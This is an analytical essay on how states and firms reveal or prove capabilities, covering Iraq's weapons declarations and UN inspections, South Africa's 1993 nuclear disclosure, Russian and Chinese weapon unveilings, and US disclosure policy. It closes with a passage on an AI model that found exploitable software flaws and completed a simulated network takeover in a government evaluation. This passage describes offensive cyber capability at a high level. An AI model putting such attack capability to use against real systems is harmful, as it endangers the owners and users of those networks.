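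Iraq first admitted to a biological weapons programme in 1995. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, told the head of UNSCOM that Iraq would satisfy him on biological weapons if he reported favourably on missiles and chemical weapons. He did, and Aziz made a partial admission. A few weeks later Husayn Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the manager of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq quickly admitted much more before he could reveal it, and led inspectors to a hoard of documents at a chicken farm. Kamil also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, which was largely true. But the admissions prompted by his defection had shown that Iraq's earlier declarations were false, so an observer could reasonably wonder whether another defector would reveal more.

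Two discoveries in 1998 ended the inspections. American tests found traces of the nerve agent VX on fragments of missile warheads, although Iraq had always said that it never put VX into weapons. French and Swiss laboratories could not settle the question. In July an inspector at Iraqi air force headquarters found a document listing the chemical bombs that Iraq had used against Iran, and Iraqi officials took it from the inspector. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of Duelfer's report, explains that the officials feared Iran would use such papers to claim compensation. The inspectors concluded that Iraq was still hiding weapons, and the Iraqis came to believe that no amount of cooperation would satisfy the inspectors. UNSCOM left in December, just before four days of American and British bombing, and UN weapons inspectors did not return for nearly four years.

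### What the inspectors could and could not check

Under the threat of invasion, Iraq agreed in September 2002 to readmit inspectors, and on 7 December it submitted a declaration of some 12,000 pages. Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, the inspection body that had replaced UNSCOM. In *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, Blix (2003) reported that Iraq had given his teams access to every site they requested, with only one delay. But most of the declaration reprinted earlier documents, and he found no new evidence in it that would settle the unresolved questions.

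| Subject | What Iraq said | Why inspectors doubted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | It made about 8,500 litres and destroyed them in 1991 | It gave no convincing evidence of the destruction |
| Nutrients for growing bacteria | It had declared all its imports | The declaration left out a table showing some 650 kg, and someone had renumbered the pages |
| Chemical bombs | It used 19,500 between 1983 and 1988 | The air force document gave 13,000 |
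| VX | It made a few tonnes of poor quality and never put it in weapons | One of Iraq's own documents indicated higher purity |

The inspectors were trying to check that what Iraq still had equalled what it had made or imported, minus what it had used and destroyed. For the bombs, the two Iraqi figures differed by 6,500, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix told reporters that UNSCOM had calculated that Iraq could have produced about 24,000 litres of anthrax (UN News, *Iraqi declaration leaves many questions unanswered, UN experts tell Security Council*). That left up to 15,500 litres that Iraq might have made and never declared. These gaps in the records could have come from careless wartime bookkeeping as easily as from hidden weapons. Blix said the unresolved questions neither showed that Iraq had such weapons nor ruled it out.

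Inspectors did much better with things they could see or measure. They established that one Iraqi missile had flown 183 kilometres in a test, beyond the permitted 150, and on 1 March 2003 Iraq began destroying missiles of that type. The IAEA also had an easier task than Blix, because a nuclear weapons programme needs large installations and the agency had removed Iraq's weapons-usable material years before. PBS (2003) reported that its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, said in January that he needed a "few months" more. On 7 March he told the Security Council that he had found no sign of a revived programme. By the time the UN withdrew its staff on 18 March, Blix's teams had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and had found some empty chemical warheads but no stockpile.

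Iraq's behaviour sustained suspicion. By late January, UNMOVIC had asked to interview 11 people in private, and all had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or speaking at a government office. Iraq listed about 400 people who had worked on its chemical, biological and missile programmes, although UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500. Inspectors also found about 3,000 pages of documents, many about uranium enrichment, in a scientist's home.

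An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004) called the rejected declaration the most accurate account of Iraq's weapons programmes yet compiled. The declaration's central claim was right, and Duelfer's investigators found no militarily significant stocks. But the missing table gave inspectors good reason to distrust the details, and Iraq could not expect others to believe its conclusion when it had edited the evidence.

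### How little a denial proves

Suppose that an observer in Washington is 80 per cent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons. A disarmed Iraq would certainly declare that it had none. An armed Iraq would almost certainly say the same, because a confession would give its enemies grounds for war, so put that chance at 95 per cent. After reading the declaration, the observer should believe that Iraq is armed with probability

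(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1) = 79 per cent.

The denial changes the estimate by one point. It would have little more effect on an open-minded observer, whose estimate would fall from 50 per cent to 49. Finding a single hidden stockpile would make either observer certain at once.

The lack of evidence in Iraq's declaration may have mattered more than the denial itself. Suppose an observer puts the chance that Iraq is armed at 80 per cent. An armed Iraq would submit so little evidence 90 per cent of the time, and the observer assumes that a disarmed Iraq, having nothing to hide, would do so only 30 per cent of the time. That evidence alone would raise the estimate to 92 per cent. But a disarmed Iraq that had destroyed its records, and whose officials were afraid to talk, might also submit so little evidence 90 per cent of the time. In that case the estimate should stay at 80 per cent,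 and the observer would be wrong to expect fuller evidence from a disarmed dictatorship.

Inspections could move the estimate further, depending on how well the observer thought Iraq could hide weapons. The figures below start from 79 per cent and assume that inspectors find none.

| Chance that an armed Iraq would escape detection | Estimate that Iraq is armed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 77% |
| 50% | 66% |
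| 10% | 28% |

Many Western analysts would have put themselves near the top of this table, because Iraq had concealed a biological weapons programme from inspectors for four years. Duelfer told the Senate after the war that Iraq's decision to readmit inspectors had been a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles (PBS, 2004). This reasoning is sound if an armed Iraq would have kept them out. However, an armed Iraq facing invasion might also have let them in and hoped they would miss the weapons.

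### Iran, or frightened officials

One explanation for Iraq's conduct is that Saddam wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had weapons. Duelfer writes that Saddam said he had purposely left an ambiguous impression to deter Iran. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saddam's Weapons Bluff Aimed at Iran* quotes notes of his FBI interviews, which record his view that UN inspectors would have shown the Iranians "where to inflict maximum damage to Iraq". He said this worried him more than anything the United States might do if he kept the inspectors out.

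The National Security Archive summarises one interview with Saddam Hussein as an admission that he lied about his weapons to keep Iran guessing. The quoted notes support a narrower claim, that he refused inspections because they would expose his real defences. A leader can do that without pretending to have weapons such as anthrax. Saddam's government publicly denied having such weapons throughout, which would be unusual if he were bluffing.

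Saddam's colleagues gave conflicting accounts of whether he was bluffing. Ali Hasan al-Majid, his cousin and adviser, said that Saddam wanted to avoid looking weak and was deceiving the world about his weapons, although he never admitted this or discussed deception as a policy. Aziz's account suggests otherwise. In The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, David Kay, Duelfer's predecessor, recalls asking Aziz why Saddam had not kept his weapons if he feared Iran so much. Aziz answered that the Israelis or the Americans would deal with Iran. If Saddam believed that, he had less need to bluff. All these men were either prisoners or describing what prisoners had said. Saddam in particular cared about his place in history, which gave him a reason to claim that he had outwitted Iran rather than misjudged the United States.

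Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, puts more weight on Iraq's past lies and on the workings of its government. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), she argues that Iraqi leaders could not get the sanctions lifted either by revealing more or by continuing to deny. A new admission proved that the previous declaration had been false, and a refusal to admit anything left the questions open. She also argues that Saddam could not rely on his officials to carry out his orders. According to the Belfer Center's announcement of one of her seminars, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

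The officials had reason to be careful. In 1998, three years after Saddam's order to cooperate, the brigadier who failed to hide the air force document was sentenced to five to ten years in prison for it, according to the head of the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors. In January 2003, Iraq's military industries ordered their directors to hand over any banned weapons and threatened severe penalties if they did not. An official who now found an old file could be punished for having kept it, and might think it safer to burn it.

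Iraqi officials also had many secrets unrelated to banned weapons. *Regime Strategic Intent* lists illegal purchases of conventional arms, evidence of human rights abuses, and anything that might reveal Saddam's whereabouts. In late 1998 he ordered officials to keep inspectors out of a party headquarters because he believed the inspectors would help American aircraft find him. Inspectors at the gate and analysts studying satellite images could not easily tell whether guards were protecting Saddam or nerve gas.

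Saddam's fear of Iran helps to explain why he kept inspectors out between 1998 and 2002. It does not fit his conduct afterwards, because in December 2002 he told his commanders to open everything to the inspectors, including battle plans if they asked. The evasions that continued after that order are easier to explain by officials' fear and unrelated secrets. The evidence for this second explanation is somewhat better because it includes what officials did as well as what prisoners said.

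### The problem of two audiences

Gilpatric's message in 1961 suited both of its foreign audiences because the United States wanted its allies and its enemy to believe it was strong. Saddam, however, needed the Security Council to believe that he was weak and Iran to doubt it. In a June 2000 speech, he said that Iraq could not be expected to give up its rifle and live with a sword while its neighbour had a rifle. He later told his FBI interrogator that he had meant the speech for both the Council and Iran. Iran could take it as a warning, but American officials could also take it as an admission that Iraq still had banned weapons.

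Saddam could not easily have told Washington the truth about his weapons without Iran learning it too. Senior Iraqis approached Washington several times in the 1990s through UN inspectors, offering a better relationship, but Washington did not take up the offers. Even if it had, a private assurance from Saddam would have carried little weight, because he could have given it whether or not it was true. Only inspectors could supply proof, and Blix reported to the Security Council in open session, where Iran could listen.

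Saddam had also let his own generals think that he had weapons of mass destruction in reserve, and when he told them in December 2002 that he had none, morale fell quickly. Some ministers still had doubts. American accusations, though based on mistaken intelligence, made Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who ran Iraq's military industries, wonder whether Saddam had hidden something. He could not see why President Bush would be so certain without good information.

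Saddam's choice about how much to reveal depended on whether he thought the United States or Iran was the greater danger. For most of the 1990s he considered an American invasion very unlikely, and he expected any attack to resemble the bombing of 1998. If he was right, openness would do little to protect him from the United States and would expose his weakness to Iran. By the time he changed his mind, Iraq had only weeks to overcome a decade of distrust. Unravelling predicts that silence about a capability can make a state look weak, but Iraq's missing records made it look armed.

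### Would Washington have acted differently?

The political scientists Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States invaded mainly to prevent Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, which would have shifted power in the region quickly and sharply. In an essay for the blog Duck of Minerva, they contrast this with the view of David Lake, who thinks the war shows the limits of explanations that assume rational leaders. If Debs and Monteiro are right, convincing proof that Iraq had no nuclear programme would have removed the main reason for the war.

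Others doubt that the weapons were decisive. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and some scholars think the Bush administration fought chiefly to demonstrate American power after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Downing Street memo, a British official's record of talks in Washington in July 2002, said that "intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". After Duelfer reported finding no stockpiles, Bush still defended the invasion on the grounds that Saddam had kept the knowledge, means and intent to make such weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. This is weak evidence of what Bush would have done had he known before the war that there were no stockpiles, because a president who has already fought a war will naturally look for another justification.

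Bush's reply does point to a limit on what Iraq could achieve by disclosure. Even perfect proof would have shown only that Iraq had no weapons in 2003. Duelfer concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his capability once sanctions ended. The *Taipei Times* dismissed this as hearsay, and Duelfer found no written plan. Still, an American official who shared Duelfer's view could have believed the declaration and wanted Saddam gone anyway.

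Believing Iraq would probably have mattered more among the governments and legislators whose support Bush needed than with Bush himself. The British government cited Iraq's weapons to justify the war, and many members of Congress cited them to explain their votes to authorise force in October 2002. Without that argument Bush would have found it harder to go to war, though he might still have done so. There was also little time left by early 2003. Duelfer notes that the United States could not have kept so large a force around Iraq for long, while ElBaradei was asking for months more for inspections.

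### South Africa's disclosure in 1993

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament that the country had secretly built six nuclear weapons and since dismantled them. Like Iraq, South Africa had taken its weapons apart without foreign witnesses and destroyed many of the design documents. It had also kept quiet about the programme for nearly two years after joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Yet the IAEA accepted its account within months.

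South Africa had kept the operating records of the plant that enriched its uranium. IAEA inspectors could use them to calculate how much bomb-grade uranium the plant had made and compare the result with the declared stock. They could also measure the uranium from the dismantled bombs, which still existed. The government let inspectors visit sites beyond those it had declared, talk to people who had worked on the programme, and watch workers disable the shafts dug for nuclear tests.

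President F. W. de Klerk had good reasons to want South Africa's nuclear weapons gone. He took office in 1989, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, and he was negotiating an end to white minority rule. He would also have found it hard to sustain a lie about disarming, because his opponents in the African National Congress were likely to win the coming election and take over the archives, and they had no reason to protect his secret. Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA during the South African inspections, told the Security Council in January 2003 that South Africa had disarmed by its own decision and "welcomed inspection", whereas Iraq had never genuinely accepted disarmament.

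South Africa's task was easier than Iraq's in other ways. No one was threatening to invade South Africa over discrepancies in its accounts, so inspectors could take the time to resolve them. Uranium is also far easier to account for than anthrax, because inspectors can still weigh it years after a programme has ended. They could not measure the 8,500 litres of anthrax that Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991.

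## Russian and Chinese weapons unveilings, 2015 to 2026

Since 2015 Russia and China have shown off weapons in speeches, parades and tests, and Russia has also fired some at an enemy. Showing that weapons exist is easier than proving that they don't, which Iraq could not do.

| Way of revealing | Main example | What outsiders could confirm | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parade | Beijing, 2015, 2019 and 2025 | The size and shape of the launchers | What was inside them, and whether it could hit anything |
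| Speech | Putin, March 2018 | Only what they had already learned for themselves | Whether the weapons worked |
| Test | Burevestnik, October 2025 | The launch | The distance flown, except perhaps to governments with the right sensors |
| Use in war | Oreshnik, November 2024 | That the warheads arrived, and how fast | Accuracy, and how many missiles Russia had |

### Three parades in Beijing

On 3 September 2015 China paraded the DF-21D, a ballistic missile for attacking ships, and the DF-26, which can reach the American island of Guam. Mahnken sees this as a break with China's earlier practice of hiding new weapons so that other countries would not unite against it. The army had painted the missiles' names on their sides in Latin letters, which suggests it wanted foreigners to read them. Officially the parade marked 70 years since the defeat of Japan, and President Xi Jinping announced a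 cut of 300,000 troops in his speech.

American intelligence already knew about the DF-21D anti-ship missile. Admiral Robert Willard, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, had said in 2010 that it was close to operational use. The hard part of sinking an aircraft carrier with it is finding the ship and steering the missile towards it as it moves, and a parade cannot show whether China can do this.

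The parade of 1 October 2019 included the new DF-41 ICBM and the DF-17, which carries a hypersonic glide vehicle. This type of warhead steers through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, so its path is hard to predict. The Pentagon had acknowledged Chinese tests of glide vehicles since 2014. The drones and cruise missiles that Mahnken lists as previously undisclosed were probably more surprising, at least to the public.

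On 3 September 2025, with Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un watching, China paraded land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time. A Chinese military spokesman said all the equipment in the parade was in service. Foreign analysts could not verify this, and they could not tell how much a new ICBM, the DF-61, differed from the DF-41 because the launchers looked so alike. The Pentagon had already described the submarine and aircraft missiles in its annual reports on China, and estimated that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads in 2024.

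China could have paraded empty missile tubes, much as the Soviet Union made a few bombers look like many in 1955. Foreign governments can now check a parade against satellite pictures of bases and radar tracks of test flights. China gave them better evidence than a parade in September 2024, when it notified the United States and then fired an ICBM far into the Pacific for the first time since 1980.

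### Putin's speech of March 2018

On 1 March 2018 Putin described a set of new nuclear weapons to the Russian parliament, using video and digital animation. He said Russia had developed them because the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and was building missile defences. He added that other countries had not listened to Russia before and should listen now.

An animation can show a weapon that does not exist, but the programmes behind this one were real, and Western governments knew of several. Arms Control Wonk's *Putin's wonder weapons*, a collection of posts by arms control specialists, includes a November 2015 discussion of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone then known as Status-6. Russian television had shown a diagram of it that month, supposedly by accident. The Pentagon mentioned a weapon of this kind in its Nuclear Posture Review a few weeks before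 the speech. Afterwards, a Pentagon spokeswoman said the speech had surprised nobody there.

| Weapon | Status by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kinzhal, a missile launched from aircraft | In service; Russia has used it in Ukraine since 2022 |
| Avangard, a glide vehicle launched by an ICBM | In service since 2019, according to Putin |
| Sarmat, a heavy ICBM | Tested in May 2026; Putin promised service by the end of the year |
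| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | In the "final stage" of work, according to Putin |
| Poseidon | The same |

The date for Avangard comes from a 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Путин заявил о завершающей стадии работы над «Посейдоном» и «Буревестником»*. The date has some outside support because Russian officers showed the weapon to American inspectors in November 2019 under New START, the treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear forces.

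Russian officials have been much less reliable about Sarmat. In September 2023 the head of the Russian space agency announced that it had gone on combat duty. But in May 2026 Putin said that it would go on combat duty at the end of the year, according to the Polish outlet Dziennik.pl's *Rosyjskie wojsko przeprowadziło test nowego strategicznego pocisku balistycznego*. Putin also claimed a range of up to 35,000 kilometres. No place on earth is more than about 20,000 kilometres from any other, so the extra range would matter only for flying a longer route over the South Pole to avoid defences that face north.

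Russia warned the United States and other countries before the May test. But New START had expired on 5 February 2026, so American inspectors no longer had the right to examine Russian missiles as they had examined Avangard.

Even weapons that entered service have not always matched Putin's claims. He had called Kinzhal invincible, but Ukraine says it has shot down several with American Patriot interceptors since May 2023. *New Precision Strike Weapons in the Russo-Ukrainian War*, in the Texas National Security Review, argues that analysts who predict the effects of new weapons seldom check their predictions after the weapons are used in combat.

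### Burevestnik and Poseidon

On 26 October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's armed forces, told Putin that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, according to *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. Three days later Putin told soldiers at a Moscow hospital that Russia had also tested Poseidon. The Russian defence ministry says such weapons are meant to prevent aggression against Russia and its allies.

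Gerasimov's figures give an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, about the speed of an airliner. No known cruise missile can fly nearly that far on ordinary fuel, so if the distance is right, the reactor must have worked. But a missile that takes 15 hours to arrive gives a defender much longer to find it than an ICBM does. Russia is relying on the missile's low altitude and unpredictable route to hide it.

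Norway's intelligence chief confirmed that Russia had launched the missile from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago. But Russia released no film of the flight, according to Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile* (2026). Outsiders had reason to doubt a claim made without such evidence. Censor.NET relays Western estimates that Russia had carried out at least 13 tests by 2019, of which only two were even partly successful. An explosion that year at a test site near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed five employees of the state nuclear company, and two more people died later. Putin had also claimed a successful test in 2023, according to Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023), and many Western experts were sceptical of the whole project at the time.

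In August 2026, independent analysts using commercial satellite images spotted two Il-976 aircraft at an airfield on Novaya Zemlya, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). Russia has only two of these aircraft, which follow missiles in flight and record test data. Russia therefore cannot keep a test entirely secret, and foreign governments can send ships and aircraft to watch. Those governments may know quite well how far Burevestnik flew in 2025, even though the public does not. Poseidon is harder to check because it travels underwater and Putin gave no distance for its test.

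Even if both weapons work, they change the present nuclear balance very little. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against ICBMs, and Russia already has hundreds of ICBMs. The new weapons would matter to Russia's second-strike capability only if American defences grew enormously.

### Oreshnik over Ukraine

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new missile called Oreshnik at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Associated Press' *Russia Has Used Its Hypersonic Oreshnik Missile for the First Time* (2024) describes a surveillance video in which six fireballs hit the ground at great speed. Within hours Putin warned on national television that he might next use the missile against the NATO countries that had let Ukraine fire their longer-range weapons into Russia. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the "main message" of the attack was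 a response to that decision.

The missile was less new than Putin suggested. The Pentagon said that Russia had based it on the RS-26, a missile tested years earlier, and had warned Washington shortly before the launch. *The Oreshnik Ballistic Missile*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, also links the missile to the RS-26 and concludes that the strike was probably meant more to deter NATO than to achieve anything on the battlefield. Ukrainian sources told reporters that the warheads had carried no explosives.

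Russia provided stronger evidence by using Oreshnik in war than it could have with an animation. This also gave Ukraine and its allies wreckage to study, and they got more in January 2026, when a second Oreshnik came down near Lviv.

Putin has boasted that the Oreshnik's warheads fall at up to ten times the speed of sound and that no one can intercept them (Ward, *Russia unleashes nuclear-capable Oreshnik ballistic missile in deadly overnight strike on Ukraine*, 2026). That speed is ordinary for a ballistic missile of this range. Ukraine has nothing designed to stop such a missile, but the United States and Israel do, so the three that got through in Ukraine do not show that the missile would get through elsewhere. *Oreshnik Misses* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) describes a leaked Russian factory letter suggesting that a guidance fault makes the missiles miss by tens of kilometres, though no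 one has independently confirmed this.

Russia said the January 2026 strike was retaliation for a Ukrainian drone attack on one of Putin's homes. The CIA had assessed that Ukraine was not targeting such a residence, according to *Russia strikes western Ukraine with Oreshnik ballistic missile* (Gak, Tarasova-Markina and colleagues, 2026). The British, French and German leaders called the strike "escalatory and unacceptable". Russia fired the missile a third time on 24 May. By September a member of the Russian parliament was threatening a fourth strike in revenge for a naval drone attack on Sochi, according to *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* (Mukhina, 2026).

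Some commentators took the missile seriously. An article in Responsible Statecraft called the Dnipro strike "a studied demonstration of shock and awe tactics" and argued that Oreshnik would overmatch the Western missiles Ukraine was using. NATO's spokeswoman said on the day of the strike that the missile would neither change the course of the war nor deter the allies from supporting Ukraine. Governments have a reason to sound calm even when they are alarmed, as Stalin did about the American atomic bomb, so their actions are better evidence of what they believe than their statements.

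Ukraine kept firing American and British missiles into Russia in the weeks after the Dnipro strike. The Pentagon restricted Ukraine's use of American missiles for part of 2025, but Donald Trump had criticised such strikes before he took office, and Ukraine announced another such strike in November 2025. By late 2026 Ukraine was attacking Russia harder than ever, increasingly with its own weapons. That November it destroyed the central road span of the bridge to Crimea with drones and missiles, according to *Putin says he will hit back hard after Ukraine strikes Crimea Bridge* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. Its attacks that month affected about 60 per cent of Russia's oil refining capacity, according to *Deep Strikes in November* (2026), a survey by the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi.

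Oreshnik did not stop Ukrainian strikes on Russia. It may have discouraged some Western government from sending Ukraine a particular weapon, and the public record might not show this. However, the United States had refused to give Ukraine Tomahawk cruise missiles before the Dnipro strike, so Oreshnik is not needed to explain that refusal.

### A model of revealing weapons in a crisis

Less than four weeks after the Dnipro strike, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen et al., 2024), a study of when a state should reveal a secret weapon in a crisis. The study predicts that Russia will be more likely than the United States to show off new weapons in the coming years, though it does not mention Oreshnik.

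The model has two states, an aggressor that wants to change the status quo and a defender that wants to keep it. Each treats the other's gain as its own loss. As in Fearon's bargaining model, neither knows how strong the other is. A disclosure is useful if it changes the rival's estimate of the disclosing state's strength enough to justify the risk that the rival will copy or counter the weapon. The study gives no equations, so a reader cannot check how large that change has to be.

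In the model, revealing a weapon makes sense in three situations. In the first, which the study calls "revealing to substitute", a state is much stronger than its rival realises and can show a new weapon instead of sending ships or troops. The study's example is a standoff between China and the Philippines, in which China might unveil a weapon rather than put more pressure on Philippine ships. This works only if the gap in strength is large and the rival notices the disclosure.

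The second is revealing to reduce risk. This applies when the two sides are about equal and the aggressor is gambling, perhaps because its leaders face losses at home and will take big risks to avoid them. The defender reveals a weapon to remind those leaders what they could lose. If China blockaded Taiwan, for instance, the United States might demonstrate a new capability while keeping its aircraft carriers further away. The defender needs to understand the rival's leaders well, because misjudging them could provoke the escalation it wants to avoid.

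In the third case, revealing to compensate, a state that has performed badly in one war reveals a new weapon because it fears that other rivals now think it weak. The study's example is Russia, after Ukraine used surplus Western equipment to destroy some of Russia's newest units. An impressive new weapon might persuade NATO to give less weight to Russia's performance in Ukraine.

Oreshnik fits the first situation poorly. Russia was already fighting Ukraine at full scale, so the missile did not replace military action there, and Russia had no large hidden advantage over NATO. It may have replaced an attack on a NATO country, which Putin threatened but had strong reasons to avoid. Putin's account of the strike is closer to the second situation, with Russia as the defender and Western governments as the gamblers. But those governments already knew that Russia could hit any city in Europe with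 nuclear weapons, so one more missile should have changed their estimates very little.

Russia's most plausible motive for publicizing the Oreshnik strike was to compensate for military failures. Jamestown Foundation's *The Kremlin Threatens European Countries Could be Oreshnik’s Next Target* describes a coordinated campaign to spread footage of the strike and exaggerate Russian strength. Putin also ordered mass production of the missile. The timing slightly weakens this explanation, because Russian troops were slowly advancing in eastern Ukraine then and their worst failures had come in 2022.

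Another problem with the compensation argument is that if states in trouble are more likely to unveil weapons, an unveiling is itself a sign of trouble. Suppose NATO analysts think Russia is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that a weak Russia would unveil a new missile 80 per cent of the time and a strong one 40 per cent. Before they examine the missile, the analysts should respond to an unveiling by raising their estimate that Russia is weak from 50 to 67 per cent. The unveiling makes Russia look stronger overall only if the missile is impressive enough to outweigh that inference.

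The model has less to say about Beijing's parades, which took place on anniversaries and not in crises.

### How Washington responded

Mahnken writes that China and Russia have revealed weapons "to strategic effect", and notes that the threat of hypersonic attack led the Pentagon to investigate new defences that could be expensive. But the threat is a separate cause from the unveiling. Congress passed a law in December 2016 ordering work on hypersonic defence. In February 2018, about two weeks before Putin's speech, the Missile Defense Agency requested about $120 million for this work, up from about $75 million the year before. The agency was responding to test flights that American intelligence had watched. Putin's speech may have made later requests easier to defend in Congress.

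The same caution applies to Golden Dome, the far larger missile defence that Trump ordered in January 2025 and later priced at $175 billion. The order came two months after the Dnipro strike and lists ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles as threats. But the Republican Party had already promised a nationwide missile shield in its July 2024 platform, and Oreshnik mainly threatens Europe. Germany, which Oreshnik threatens, had already agreed to buy Israel's Arrow 3 interceptor in 2023.

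Russia presents its new weapons as a response to American missile defences. TASS dates the start of work on Burevestnik to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which President Bush announced in December 2001. If so, American defences helped to prompt Russian weapons that Americans then cited as a reason for more defences. McNamara had warned Kosygin about this kind of race in 1967.

Trump's order on nuclear testing is more closely connected to a disclosure. On 30 October 2025, the day after Putin announced the Poseidon test, Trump wrote that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. Russia had tested nuclear-powered vehicles but had not exploded a warhead, as Peskov said publicly. The American energy secretary soon said that the tests then planned would not involve nuclear explosions. A few days later,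 Trump gave a different justification, accusing Russia and China of secret underground tests. Some of his former advisers had been calling for a return to testing since 2024.

The announcements probably affected when Trump gave the order, and perhaps whether he gave it, but he may have had other reasons. On 5 November Putin told his officials to draft proposals for possible preparations for nuclear tests. Two weapons that Russia had presented as deterrents thus contributed to talk in both governments of ending a pause in nuclear test explosions that had lasted since the early 1990s.

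### American disclosure policy since 2016

Robert Work's rule of revealing weapons to deter and concealing them to fight came from a Pentagon effort to stay ahead of Russia and China through new technology. The Pentagon was already applying the rule in February 2016, when Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced that the Navy had adapted the SM-6, an anti-aircraft missile, to hit ships. Early in 2017 the Pentagon released film of fighter jets dropping 103 small drones that then flew as a swarm. Rivals learned what each weapon could do but little about how to stop it.

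Officials apply the rule unevenly. Mahnken argues that bureaucratic habit and classification guides often settle what stays secret, and that only leaders as senior as the secretary of defense can weigh the competing interests. He also expects the risks of disclosure to count for more than its hypothetical benefits. Washington understands China and Russia less well than it understood the Soviet Union in the 1980s, which makes their reactions to disclosure harder to predict. He wants the United States to study Chinese and Russian unveilings closely, partly to avoid spending money to counter exaggerated threats.

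The argument has been sharpest over space weapons, where secrecy is unusually strict. General John Hyten, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces, complained publicly that deterrence does not happen in the classified world. In August 2021 *Breaking Defense*, a trade publication, reported that the Pentagon had been close to unveiling a secret space weapon, and perhaps demonstrating it, but had postponed this as the Afghan government collapsed.

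In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of ground-launched missiles, because the debris endangers other spacecraft. The promise ruled out the most dramatic kind of demonstration, but the United States had already shown this ability in 2008 by shooting down one of its own failing satellites. The US Space Force acknowledges that it has jammers that can block satellite communications, but doesn't disclose the technical details that would help a rival work around them.

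At the end of 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved new classification rules for space programmes. John Plumb, the Pentagon's head of space policy, said the main aim was to move information from special access programmes, which very few people may enter, to the ordinary top secret level. More American commanders and some allies could then plan with weapons they had not been allowed to know about. He said he was less concerned with making the information public, so the change did little to inform Moscow or Beijing about what they might face.

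## What AI laboratories and governments disclosed in 2026, and how rivals responded

The Pentagon's classification rules apply to weapons that the government owns or pays for. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, are built by private companies, which in 2026 largely decided for themselves what to publish about their models. A company usually discloses information because it wants customers, investors or safer software, or because a regulator requires it to. Foreign governments also read these disclosures, whether or not U.S. officials intended them to.

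### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had worked out how to exploit many of them. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could repair their software before other developers built models with the same skill. SecurityWeek reported that *Fortune* had published a story about the model less than two weeks before the announcement, so its existence was already known, though Anthropic could still choose what else to reveal about it.

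An unknown software flaw is an extreme case of a clandestine capability, because a repair can make it worthless within days. An intelligence agency that found one would often keep it secret, but Anthropic wanted such flaws repaired. It described a few that programmers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

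For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, and no one can feasibly recover the text from the hash. Once programmers have repaired a flaw, Anthropic can release its description, and anyone can compute the hash and confirm that the company had that text in April. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the text describes a serious flaw, a trivial one or nothing at all. This only partly solves the problem of proving a secret without giving it away, because Anthropic can complete the proof only after the secret has lost its value.

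Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, a document that describes a model and its test results. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published a model card without releasing the model commercially.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided the best outside check. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Anthropic's next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

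A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Chance alone could explain the difference between 3 and 6. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

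An attacker may not need a high success rate. If each attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time and failures don't hinder later attempts, five attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. But AISI's network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the owner might notice the first failure and block further attempts. AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

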